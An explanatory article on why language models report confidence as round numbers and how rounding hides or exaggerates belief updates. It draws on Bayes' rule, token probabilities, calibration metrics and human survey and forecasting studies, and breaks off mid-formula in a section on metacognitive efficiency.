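# Rounded Probabilities and Belief Updating in Language Models

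## What a model says, what it might have said, and what it believes

People who use large language models often want a probability along with an answer, and they usually get one by asking. The model then writes a figure such as 90%. This is its stated probability, which papers also call verbalized confidence. Stated probabilities cluster on a few round values. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Rescaling confidence* that when two open models write a confidence between 0 and 100, more than nine tenths of the probability on the most likely continuations falls on multiples of five. This clustering matters for research on belief updating, the study of how a model's probabilities change when it receives new information, because researchers mostly compare one written number with another.

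*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes a street where the ground is wet and passers-by carry umbrellas. An observer would infer that it has rained, but would be less confident after hearing about a water-splashing festival nearby. Suppose a model writes 90% for rain both with and without the news of the festival.

The festival may not have affected the model's estimate, or the estimate may have fallen, for example from 91 to 89, with both rounded to 90. People round in the same way. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reviews research in which listeners take a number like 50 as approximate and 52 as exact, so a model trained on human writing might use "90" for "about 90".

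A reported probability can also stay the same because it is already at the end of the scale. If a model starts at 100% and then receives supporting evidence, its reported probability can't rise, as Jhang points out, so nobody can tell from it whether the evidence had any effect. The same problem arises at 90% for a model that in practice never writes a higher number.

Chance can also hide a real drop in a model's average answer. If the model usually writes 90 but sometimes writes 85 or 95, the second call may happen to come out high. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists random sampling, computer arithmetic that does not repeat exactly and silent model updates among the causes of such variation. It warns that repeat calls are still needed when the randomness setting is zero.

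### How far the number should move

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence warrants. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use it in the form of ratios, which for a claim that is either true or false reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a claim before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability after. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the prior for rain is 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the evidence is that a festival is taking place. If the festival is three times as probable without rain as with it, the likelihood ratio is 1/3. Multiplying the prior odds by 1/3 gives odds of 3 to 1, so the posterior is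 75%.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of 90% are ln(9), or 2.20, and the logarithm of 1/3 is −1.10. Their sum is 1.10, which is 75% again. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength brings the sum to 0, or 50%. Each piece of evidence lowers the log-odds by 1.10, but the first lowers the probability by 15 percentage points and the second by 25.

Rounding does the most harm when evidence is weak. A likelihood ratio of 0.8 lowers a probability of 90% to 87.8%, but a model that rounds to the nearest five percentage points will still write 90%. In everyday cases, though, an outsider seldom knows the correct ratio. Jhang's test sentences are labeled only with the direction in which the probability should move, so the experiment can show that it moved the wrong way or didn't change, but not that it moved too little.

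### How the number comes out

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of asking a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The software may pick "99" and then "%", making the reply "99%".

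A model's vocabulary determines whether it samples "99" as one token or two. Llama-3 has a single token for it, while Qwen and Gemma models write each digit separately, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that the latest open GPT models, like the newer Llamas, have a single token for every number of up to three digits.

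Now suppose that a model with whole-number tokens is about to write its probability of rain. It gives "90" a probability of 0.58, and "85" and "95" a probability of 0.21 each. The 0.58 is the chance that the model will write "90", not a measure of how likely rain is. A model could give "90" a probability of 1 and still be uncertain about rain. Suppose that after the news of the festival, the probabilities become 0.55 for "90", 0.35 for "85" and 0.10 for "95". The most likely reply is still 90, but the average of the possible replies has fallen from 90 to 88.75.

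That average describes what the model might have said, and it depends partly on the user's settings. The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. Halving it in this example raises the first 0.58 to 0.79, with no change in the model or the evidence. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice. They argue that even then, any single reported confidence is one of several the model could have given.

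### Four readings of confidence

The stated probability is the number the model happens to sample when it writes its answer. Three other measures use the probabilities from which the text is sampled, and researchers often call all of them "confidence".

Answer-token probability is the probability a model assigns to the answer itself, such as the words "David Fincher" after the question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, computed it for five open models on four sets of questions, taking the geometric mean over each answer's tokens so that long answers would not score lower for their length. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability.

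But these probabilities apply to words rather than to the claims a model might believe. A model can affirm that Fincher directed the film with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low. Adding the probabilities of the synonyms helps, but some probability will be on "probably", and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably" into one degree of belief.

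Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a measure called P(True). The model first proposes an answer. The researchers then show it that answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Because the question is directly about correctness, researchers do not have to account for the many ways of phrasing an answer, but the wording of the prompt can still change the result.

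The distribution over confidence digits stays closest to the stated number. When a model writes "95%", it has also given probabilities to digits other than 9 and 5, and Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, average over them:

Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits 0 to 9. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, it contributes 88. If the units digit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, it contributes 2, for a total of 90. The formula is an approximation because the units probabilities depend on the tens digit, and the usual interfaces return them only for the tens digit that was sampled. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids the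 problem by using only the first digit after "0." and counting each digit as the middle of its interval, so that a 9 with probability 1 becomes 0.95.

When a service doesn't provide token probabilities, repeated calls are a rough substitute. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 independent replies, its confidence in that answer can be read as about 95%.

### Scoring a probability against the facts

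Most work on model confidence compares it with outcomes, using a handful of measures.

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 answers at 45%, 45 are correct |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bins | 60 answers at 90% with 75% correct, and 40 at 70% with 65% correct, give 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11 |
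| Brier score | Mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1 | A 90% report scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false |
| AUROC | Chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties worth half | Correct answers at 95 and 90 against wrong ones at 90 and 60 win 3.5 of 4 comparisons, or 0.875 |

Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher values are better for AUROC. Always reporting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and random confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.5. None of these metrics measures how a model's stated probability changes. For example, a model that reports 90% for every question has an ECE of zero if it is right nine times in ten.

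The Brier score can also encourage people to report their beliefs honestly. A forecaster whose pay depends on the score earns most, on average, by reporting her real degree of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method fails with a language model because it cannot collect the payment.

### What "belief" means here

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers a working definition: a model has a belief about a claim to the extent that one hidden number between 0 and 1 predicts its answers to many different questions about that claim. This definition requires no payment and no view about minds. Smolin and Wilder asked each of nine models 16 questions on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of survey experiments. Some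 questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a number inferred from one group of answers ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse.

In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers, which supports simply asking the model for a probability. However, this result concerns differences between cases. A scale with steps of five percentage points can separate a healthy patient from a sick one and still miss a two-point change in the probability for either patient.

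A model's belief also depends partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so a model's belief can differ between two calls that contain the same evidence.

In addition to good prediction, Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal marker of truth that the model uses to produce its output. They judge candidates by accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive. There may not even be a single number that represents a model's confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds confidence information inside a Gemma model that the token probabilities of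 its answers do not account for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that several attributions of belief may predict behavior equally well, with no fact to decide between them. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models update under social pressure, does not assume that reported probabilities match internal states. It argues that a model whose reported probabilities break Bayes' rule is a poor aid to decisions whatever happens inside it.

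### When an unchanged number hides a change

Evidence of hidden updating requires that the stated probability stay the same while a finer reading moves in the direction the evidence supports. The finer reading must also move further or more often than chance and repeat calls would produce. If it moves the right way in 52 of 100 such cases, the result is consistent with chance. Repeat calls show how much a reading varies without new evidence.

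More decimal places alone don't show that a model is following the evidence. Jhang's experiment collected each prior and posterior in separate calls, so the earlier number was never in the model's input, and it repeated every condition for 20 items to measure variation between calls. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave a single probability, 23% of the sentences that should have raised it left it unchanged. When Jhang instead asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, that figure fell to 5%, but reversals, in which the number moves against the evidence, rose from 14% to 34%. Across strengthening and weakening sentences together, the share of movements in the right direction stayed at 66%. The finer format produced more movement, but on balance the added movement didn't follow the evidence.

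OpenAI's much stronger gpt-6.1-sol behaved differently. The same change of format raised its share of correct movements from 82.5% to 87.1% and hardly changed reversals, as one would expect if rounding had concealed some small updates. But asking for five weighted estimates is different from asking for one probability, so a number that appears only in response to the new question may not have been the basis for the old answer.

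## What rounding does to updates: the arithmetic and the evidence from people

Rounding can hide a change in belief or make a small change look large. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that it has rained, and she reports her probabilities to the nearest multiple of 5%. She then receives independent pieces of evidence, each 1.2 times as probable if it has rained as if it hasn't. Her odds start at 9 to 1, and each piece multiplies them by 1.2.

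| Pieces of evidence | Exact belief | Stated, if she keeps the exact belief | Stated, if she restarts from her last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 91.5% | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 92.8% | 95 | 90 |
| 3 | 94.0% | 95 | 90 |
| 4 | 94.9% | 95 | 90 |
| 5 | 95.7% | 95 | 90 |

The first piece of evidence raises her belief by 1.5 points, but she still says 90. The second raises it by only 1.3 points, yet her stated probability rises from 90 to 95. She keeps saying 95 until the ninth piece, when her belief passes 97.5% and she says 100.

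The last column describes an observer who remembers only that she said 90. She applies each new piece of evidence to that number, gets 91.5, and says 90 again. She would still say 90 after a hundred pieces of evidence, even though they would make rain almost certain.

After one piece of evidence, the two observers give the same answer for different reasons. The first has updated, but rounding hides the change until more evidence accumulates. The second restarts from her rounded answer, which discards the evidence. We can distinguish them by adding more evidence piece by piece, or by comparing their answers when the same evidence is presented all at once. Five pieces together have a likelihood ratio of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, which raises 90% to 95.7%, so both observers say 95. The second observer therefore ends at 95 if she hears everything together, but at 90 if she hears it piece by piece.

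Restarting also makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose one piece of evidence favors rain by a factor of 1.3 and another counts against it by the same factor, so that they cancel exactly. If the favorable piece comes first, it raises 90% to 92.1%, which she states as 90. The unfavorable piece then lowers 90% to 87.4%, which she states as 85. In the opposite order, she goes from 90 to 85 and back to 90.

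A language model could lose evidence in this way if it reads its own earlier number and works from it. This could not happen in Jhang's experiment, because every number came from a separate call.

### What an observed change can mean

Someone who treats the jump from 90 to 95 as exact will overestimate the evidence. Moving from exactly 90% to exactly 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 2.1, but the evidence that triggered the jump had a ratio of 1.2. In general, when the reported number moves from 90 to 95, the underlying belief could have moved from 92.4% to 92.6%, or from 87.5% to 97.4%. If the reported number stays at 90, the belief could still have moved anywhere between 87.5% and 92.5%.

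Averages over many different claims are more trustworthy. Suppose the starting beliefs are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries and each rises by 1.5 points. About 30% of the stated answers will jump by five points as the beliefs cross a boundary, and the other 70% won't change. The average stated change is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points, so the average can be accurate even when most answers stay the same. This calculation fails if the beliefs bunch together. If they all start at exactly 90%, for example, none crosses a boundary and the average stated change is zero.

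### Five points are worth more evidence near the ends

The amount of evidence needed to move a belief by five points depends on the starting probability. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to move a belief across the whole interval that rounds to a given number.

| Stated probability | Beliefs that round to it | Width in log-odds | Likelihood ratio needed to cross it | Pieces of evidence at 1.2 each |
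|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5% to 52.5% | 0.20 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| 75 | 72.5% to 77.5% | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 87.5% to 92.5% | 0.57 | 1.76 | 3.1 |
| 95 | 92.5% to 97.5% | 1.15 | 3.16 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 97.5% and above | unlimited | none is enough | none is enough |

The likelihood ratio in each row is the odds at the top of the interval divided by the odds at the bottom. For 95 the odds are 39 and 12.3, and for 50 they are 1.105 and 0.905.

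Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 moves a belief of 50% to 54.5%, which rounds to 55% if the observer rounds to the nearest five. The same evidence moves a belief of 95% to 95.8%, which still rounds to 95%. A reader who sees only the rounded numbers might conclude that the observer is open to evidence about the first claim and stubborn about the second, even though the observer gave the evidence the same weight in both cases.

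An answer rounded to 100 can hide the effect of contrary evidence as well as supporting evidence. A belief of 99% falls below 97.5% only when the evidence against it has a likelihood ratio above 2.5. For a belief of 99.9%, the ratio must be above 25. Experiments that start from claims respondents consider nearly certain will therefore show little movement, even when the underlying belief changes.

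### What rounding costs in accuracy

Rounding has a much smaller effect on the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p, and events of this kind do happen with frequency p, but she states r. Her average Brier score is then

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the score she would get by stating p, so rounding adds (r − p)². With steps of five points, the rounding error is at most 0.025, which adds at most 0.000625 to the score. If errors of every size up to that limit are equally common, the average increase is 0.05²/12, or about 0.0002.

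The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes errors near 0 and 1 far more heavily than the Brier score does. Rounding 52% to 50%, 93% to 95% or 98% to 100% changes the forecast by two percentage points and adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score in each case. The expected logarithmic penalty rises by 0.0008 in the first case and 0.0038 in the second. In the third it is infinite, because the forecaster gave zero probability to an outcome that happens 2% of the time.

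Rounding can erase an update while barely affecting accuracy. When the observer says 90 instead of 91.5, her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.00023, but her answer leaves out everything she learned from the first piece of evidence. It would take about 5,300 independent questions of this kind for the average difference in score between the two answers to reach twice its standard error, so a respondent can have an excellent record even if small updates never appear in her answers.

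### Rounding the forecasts of a tournament

The largest test of how rounding affects human judgment used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, gave some of them an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and named the top 2% "superforecasters" each year.

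Participants could enter any percentage, but 49% of their forecasts were multiples of ten and a further 25% were other multiples of five. Survey researchers call this concentration on favored values "heaping."

The researchers divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much this worsened the Brier score on each question. They chose the number of bins to match the language of intelligence reports: seven for a list of phrases such as "very likely", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for verbs such as "we judge".

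| Group | Mean Brier score | Loss with 7 bins | Loss with 3 bins | Loss with 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Better forecasters lost more from rounding. Superforecasters' percentage losses were very large partly because their scores were so small to begin with. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises the score to 0.0051, which is more than twelve times as high but still tiny. With seven bins, the median loss for superforecasters was 10.2%, a quarter of the mean.

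The loss also varied across the scale. With seven bins, superforecasters lost an average of 1.8% in the middle bin and 85.8% in the end bins. For the whole pool of forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. The formula for the loss from rounding assumes that beliefs match frequencies, but rounding can help when forecasters are overconfident. Replacing an overconfident forecaster's 99% with 93%, the midpoint of the top bin, can bring her closer to the truth. Rounding to the nearest 5% wouldn't help in this way, because it turns 98% into 100%.

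To measure how fine a probability scale people can use to good effect, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins at which a person's median loss from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. For superforecasters the average was 11.3 bins, each about nine points wide. Five-point steps are finer than that, but they could still cause a real loss that is too small to detect in a few hundred questions.

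People who practiced more, worked in teams or had received the training could use more bins. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy. The researchers had also expected rounding to hurt people more if a larger share of their forecasts were not multiples of ten, but the data did not show this. So an answer of 87% does not by itself show that the person can tell 87% from 85%.

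A drawback of bins is that the result depends on where their edges fall. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *precision of sets of forecasts*, considers adding a little random noise to each forecast in log-odds and scoring it again. If the score hardly changes, the forecasts were not precise to that level. The result still depends on the choice of score. Ignoring one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 worsens the Brier score by about 0.002 for a belief of 50%, and by about 0.00006 for a belief of 95%.

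The tournament evidence has a more basic limit for belief updating, because the forecasters never had to reason from the rounded numbers. The researchers did the coarse rounding after people had made their forecasts. The losses therefore show what a reader misses when someone coarsens a good forecast, but not what happens when a person rounds, forgets the exact figure and makes the next update from the rounded one.

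### How people round in surveys

The tournament attracted volunteers who liked forecasting, whereas the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, has asked ordinary people for the "percent chance" of many future events, such as living to 75 or leaving an inheritance. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) looked at all of a person's answers in the 2006 round together to infer how coarsely that person rounds. Someone who answers 30, 70 and 50 to different questions, and never gives anything finer than a multiple of ten, probably rounds to the nearest ten. Her 50 then stands for anything from 45 to 55, and a careful analysis should use that interval instead of the number.

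Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended this to seven waves of the survey between 2002 and 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. Rounding was a fairly stable personal habit. When the researchers sorted people by the finest kind of number they used, about 80% were in the same or a neighboring category two years later. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less.

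About half of the respondents also rounded more coarsely between 25 and 75 than near the ends of the scale, while only about 5% did the opposite. A typical person might use 5 and 85 near the ends but only 30, 40 and 60 in the middle. Almost nobody gave a number such as 47. The values 25 and 75 were more popular than other numbers ending in five, perhaps because they mean "1 in 4" and "3 in 4".

Rounding more finely near 0% and 100% partly makes up for the uneven steps in log-odds. For someone who rounds to whole percentages there, the interval that rounds to 95% runs from 94.5% to 95.5%. A likelihood ratio of 1.24 is enough to cross it, which is close to the 1.22 needed at 50% with steps of five percentage points. But the researchers classified only 9% to 23% of respondents, depending on the topic, as rounding to whole percentages near the ends.

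Coarse rounding can badly distort comparisons between people. Giustinelli and colleagues illustrate this with two respondents who round to the nearest 25. If one believes she has a 40% chance of living past 75 and the other 60%, both say 50, and the 20-point difference disappears. If their beliefs are 37% and 38%, one says 25 and the other 50, so a one-point difference looks like 25 points. The researchers call these "boundary mistakes". The same arithmetic applies when one person reports a probability before and after seeing evidence.

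Their remedy is to replace each answer with an interval based on the person's rounding habits. For the person who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85, the 5 becomes 2.5 to 7.5 and the 30 becomes 25 to 35. The size of an update then becomes a range too. If she moves from 30 to 40, her belief may have risen by anything from almost nothing to almost 20 points. Such a range is often too wide to show whether she responded correctly to weak evidence.

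### Asking again for a finer answer

Round answers alone don't show why people round. Manski and Molinari suggested that people may simplify an exact probability they have in mind, or may have only a rough idea. To distinguish these explanations, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, added follow-up questions to the survey's 2016 wave. Interviewers asked roughly 1,250 older people without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it, then asked whether the answer was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could give an unrounded answer, or a range if they were unsure.

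About 35% said that their first answer was exact. Another 14% had rounded and now gave a single number, and 47% gave a range, including a few who had given a range from the start. The median range was 20 points wide, and a tenth of the ranges covered 80 points or more. So almost half of these people had no exact figure behind their round number that a better question could have uncovered.

The 180 people who had rounded their first answer, and who gave a single number when asked not to round, come closest to the case of an exact belief hidden by rounding. Of these, 36% gave a finer number the second time, 52% gave one of the same fineness and 12% gave a coarser one. Most of the finer answers only moved from 0, 50 or 100 to another multiple of ten. In the second round of answers, 161 of the 180 people gave a multiple of ten, and only five gave a number that was not a multiple of five. Either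 their beliefs were no more precise than that, or they were still rounding.

Second answers also differed from first ones in ways that rounding to the nearest ten cannot explain. Among people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that excluded their original number, and about half of those ranges missed it by more than ten points. Some people may have rounded very coarsely at first, and others may have changed their minds. The researchers treat the second answer as the true belief, but they concede that they cannot observe how people think and that the follow-up may have prompted some to reconsider.

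The survey also found that people gave fewer imprecise answers when a question removed some of their uncertainty. Among respondents asked for their chance of buying long-term care insurance, 42% gave imprecise answers. That share fell to 25% when they were told to assume they would not develop dementia, and to 17% when they were told to assume they would. This supports the view that many people give rough answers because they lack knowledge, not just to save effort.

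### When 50 means "no idea"

An answer of 50 may not be a probability at all. Surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had produced an implausible number of answers at exactly 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) ran two studies of this "blip" in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*. It appeared when people had to supply a number themselves and disappeared when they chose from a scale with explicit options. They proposed that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying that they have no idea.

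de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, went on to study what makes the blip larger or smaller. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, treated the surplus as a practical problem for analysts, who need to redistribute the answers that don't mean 50%. The effect concerns words as well as numbers. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that people were less prone to the blip when they received a probability as a number, with or without words, than when they received it in words alone.

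Suppose someone says 50% before hearing any evidence and 70% afterwards. If the 50% was a probability, she treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If it meant "no idea", she had no prior to update, and the 20-point change reflects her forming an opinion for the first time.

However, not every 50 should be discarded. In the dementia survey, 48% of those who first said 50 then gave a range, compared with 54% of those who first gave a number other than 0 or 50, and the two groups' ranges had the same median width. A 50% chance of dementia is a more plausible estimate than a 50% chance of a rare disease, which may be why the two sets of results differ. Other numbers can be just as uninformative as 50. *What can we learn from the fifties?*, a study of survey answers about the future, found that 50s made up at most 70% of the answers it identified as uninformative.

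In the dementia survey, 73% of the people who first answered 0 said they meant exactly 0. Their answers leave little room for rounding to hide a change in belief, although their certainty may be unjustified.

### Whether a round number is more honest

Some analysts defend rounding as more honest. If someone guesses that an event has a 31.5% chance, the decimal suggests knowledge that she doesn't have, while "about 30%" signals to listeners that they shouldn't rely on the number. In an intelligence textbook quoted by Friedman and colleagues, Lowenthal makes this case against numerical probabilities in general, asking what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The defense of rounding has some support, since listeners tend to hear round numbers as approximate.

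But a round number is an ambiguous sign that an estimate is rough. A "50" can come from someone who has tested a coin, someone making a rough estimate, or someone with no idea, and the listener has to guess which. The listener also can't tell how rough the estimate is, and vaguer wording is even less informative. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and Kennedy took the odds to be favorable.

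The alternative is to give the best estimate without rounding, along with its resilience, meaning how far it would be likely to move with more evidence or thought. A forecaster might say "31%, but an hour of research could easily move me by ten points". Readers can then combine the unrounded estimate with other numbers, and they are warned explicitly that it may change. This takes more words, and "about 30%" is good enough for a casual question. A range is a compact substitute. *Capturing richer information* points out that a range can separate people who are unsure from people who are neutral, which a single answer in the middle of a scale cannot do.

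The case for separate reports is strong when measuring updates, because resilience determines how far a probability should move. Suppose two people each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. One has never seen it tossed and considers every possible bias equally likely. The other started with the same view but has since seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the next toss is heads, Bayes' rule moves the first person to 67% and the second to only 50.05%, so the second person's rounded answer should stay at 50%.

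The coin example also shows that some learning doesn't appear even in an unrounded probability. The second person's estimate was 50% both before and after those 1,000 tosses, but the range of biases she took seriously shrank from nearly the whole scale to roughly 47–53%.

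## Six models on a 0 to 100 scale: which numbers they use and why

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, to answer eight sets of questions and report their confidence. Most of the reports were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it got 93.6% of them right and reported 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error was low, at 0.064 (the difference between 93.6% and 100%), but its reports couldn't help identify the wrong answers because they were all the same.

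In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured the rounding habit in six newer models. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, 1,319 problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty). The temperature was zero, so the software always picked the most likely token. The figures below are averages across the three tests.

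| Model | Favorite value | Share of reports at that value | Share at the top three values | Distinct values used | Accuracy at the favorite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
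| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers. All six were overconfident when they gave their most common number, by 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Qwen3-30B. That number was also a weak guide to which answers were right. On MMLU, each model was only one to five points more accurate when it gave its most common number than it was overall. Dai and Wang infer that the number works as a default output, though a model with only a rough estimate of its own accuracy would produce the same pattern.

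Heaping also appears outside question answering. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) asked two models how confident they were in their judgments about machine translation, on a scale from 0 to 1 that allowed any decimal. Every number they gave was a multiple of 0.1.

In all these tests, the model rates how sure it is of its own answer, which encourages high numbers. Questions about the world can produce more finely graded numbers. In an example from Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gpt-6.1-sol judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates instead, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%. One example can't show how common such answers are, but this one resembles the human habit of rounding more finely near the ends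 of the scale.

### Figures that cannot all be right

Several of Dai and Wang's accuracy figures are hard to believe. In all six models, the accuracy at the favorite value drops by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. Real measurements would almost never be this regular. GPT-5.2 also gets only 78% of GSM8K right, far below what Xiong and colleagues found for the much older GPT-4.

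The figures reported for Gemini contradict each other. On 1,000 MMLU questions, it gave about 820 right answers and 180 wrong ones. It stated a confidence of 100 for 661 answers, of which 83% were right. So about 549 right answers and 112 wrong ones were at 100, and those 112 are 62% of all its wrong answers. A right answer can at best tie with a wrong answer at 100, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. Even if every other comparison came out perfectly, the AUROC could not exceed 0.59. The same calculation gives limits of 0.63 for GSM8K and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, but the paper reports an average of 0.79.

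So either the accuracy figures or the AUROC figures are wrong. The heaping doesn't depend on either, and other researchers have found it with other models and tasks. The comparisons between scales are less certain because they are based on scores of this kind.

### Raised floors and odd ranges

Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the confidence scale from 0 to 20, 40 and 60 to test whether models' reports depend on the distance between the scale's two labeled ends. If they do, moving an end should move the numbers. Starting at 20 made little difference. When 60 meant "no confidence", the reports bunched near the top instead of spreading over the range from 60 to 100, as they should have. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned about 12 points on the usual scale and about 3 points on the scale from 60 to 100.

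The models also gave answers on ranges with unusual endpoints. On 0–73, 7–79 and 14–86, between 68% and 83% of reports were multiples of five, depending on the model and the range. The hardest test was 3–38, where only seven of the 36 whole numbers, or 19%, are multiples of five. Multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of the reports. The models also went outside this range more often than the others, with 9% to 21% of answers clearly outside it.

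These shares are lower than the 89% to 97% on the usual scale, but the models may be rounding just as much. Absolute certainty is 100 on the usual scale and 38 on the narrow one, and only 100 is a multiple of five. On the narrow scale, a model that wrote the top value more often would therefore lower its share of round numbers.

The 0–97 range tests whether a model writes 100 because it is the top of the scale or because of the number itself. Gemini wrote 100 in 68.4% of its reports when that was the maximum. When the maximum was 97, 93.8% of its reports were multiples of five, so at most 6.2% were 97. Gemini evidently moved to numbers such as 95 or 90, even though the instructions gave 97 the same meaning that 100 had before.

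### The reported advantage of a 0–20 scale

Dai and Wang's main recommendation is to ask for confidence from 0 to 20. They base it on metacognitive efficiency, a ratio from signal detection theory written meta-d′/d′. In its standard use in psychology, d′ describes how well a person distinguishes two kinds of stimulus, such as noise with a tone and noise without one. Meta-d′ describes, in the same units, how well her confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence reflects all the information behind her answers, and 0 means that it reflects none.

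To compute meta-d′, Dai and Wang rescale every report to run from 0 to 1 and count it as "high" if it lies above a cut. Then

meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

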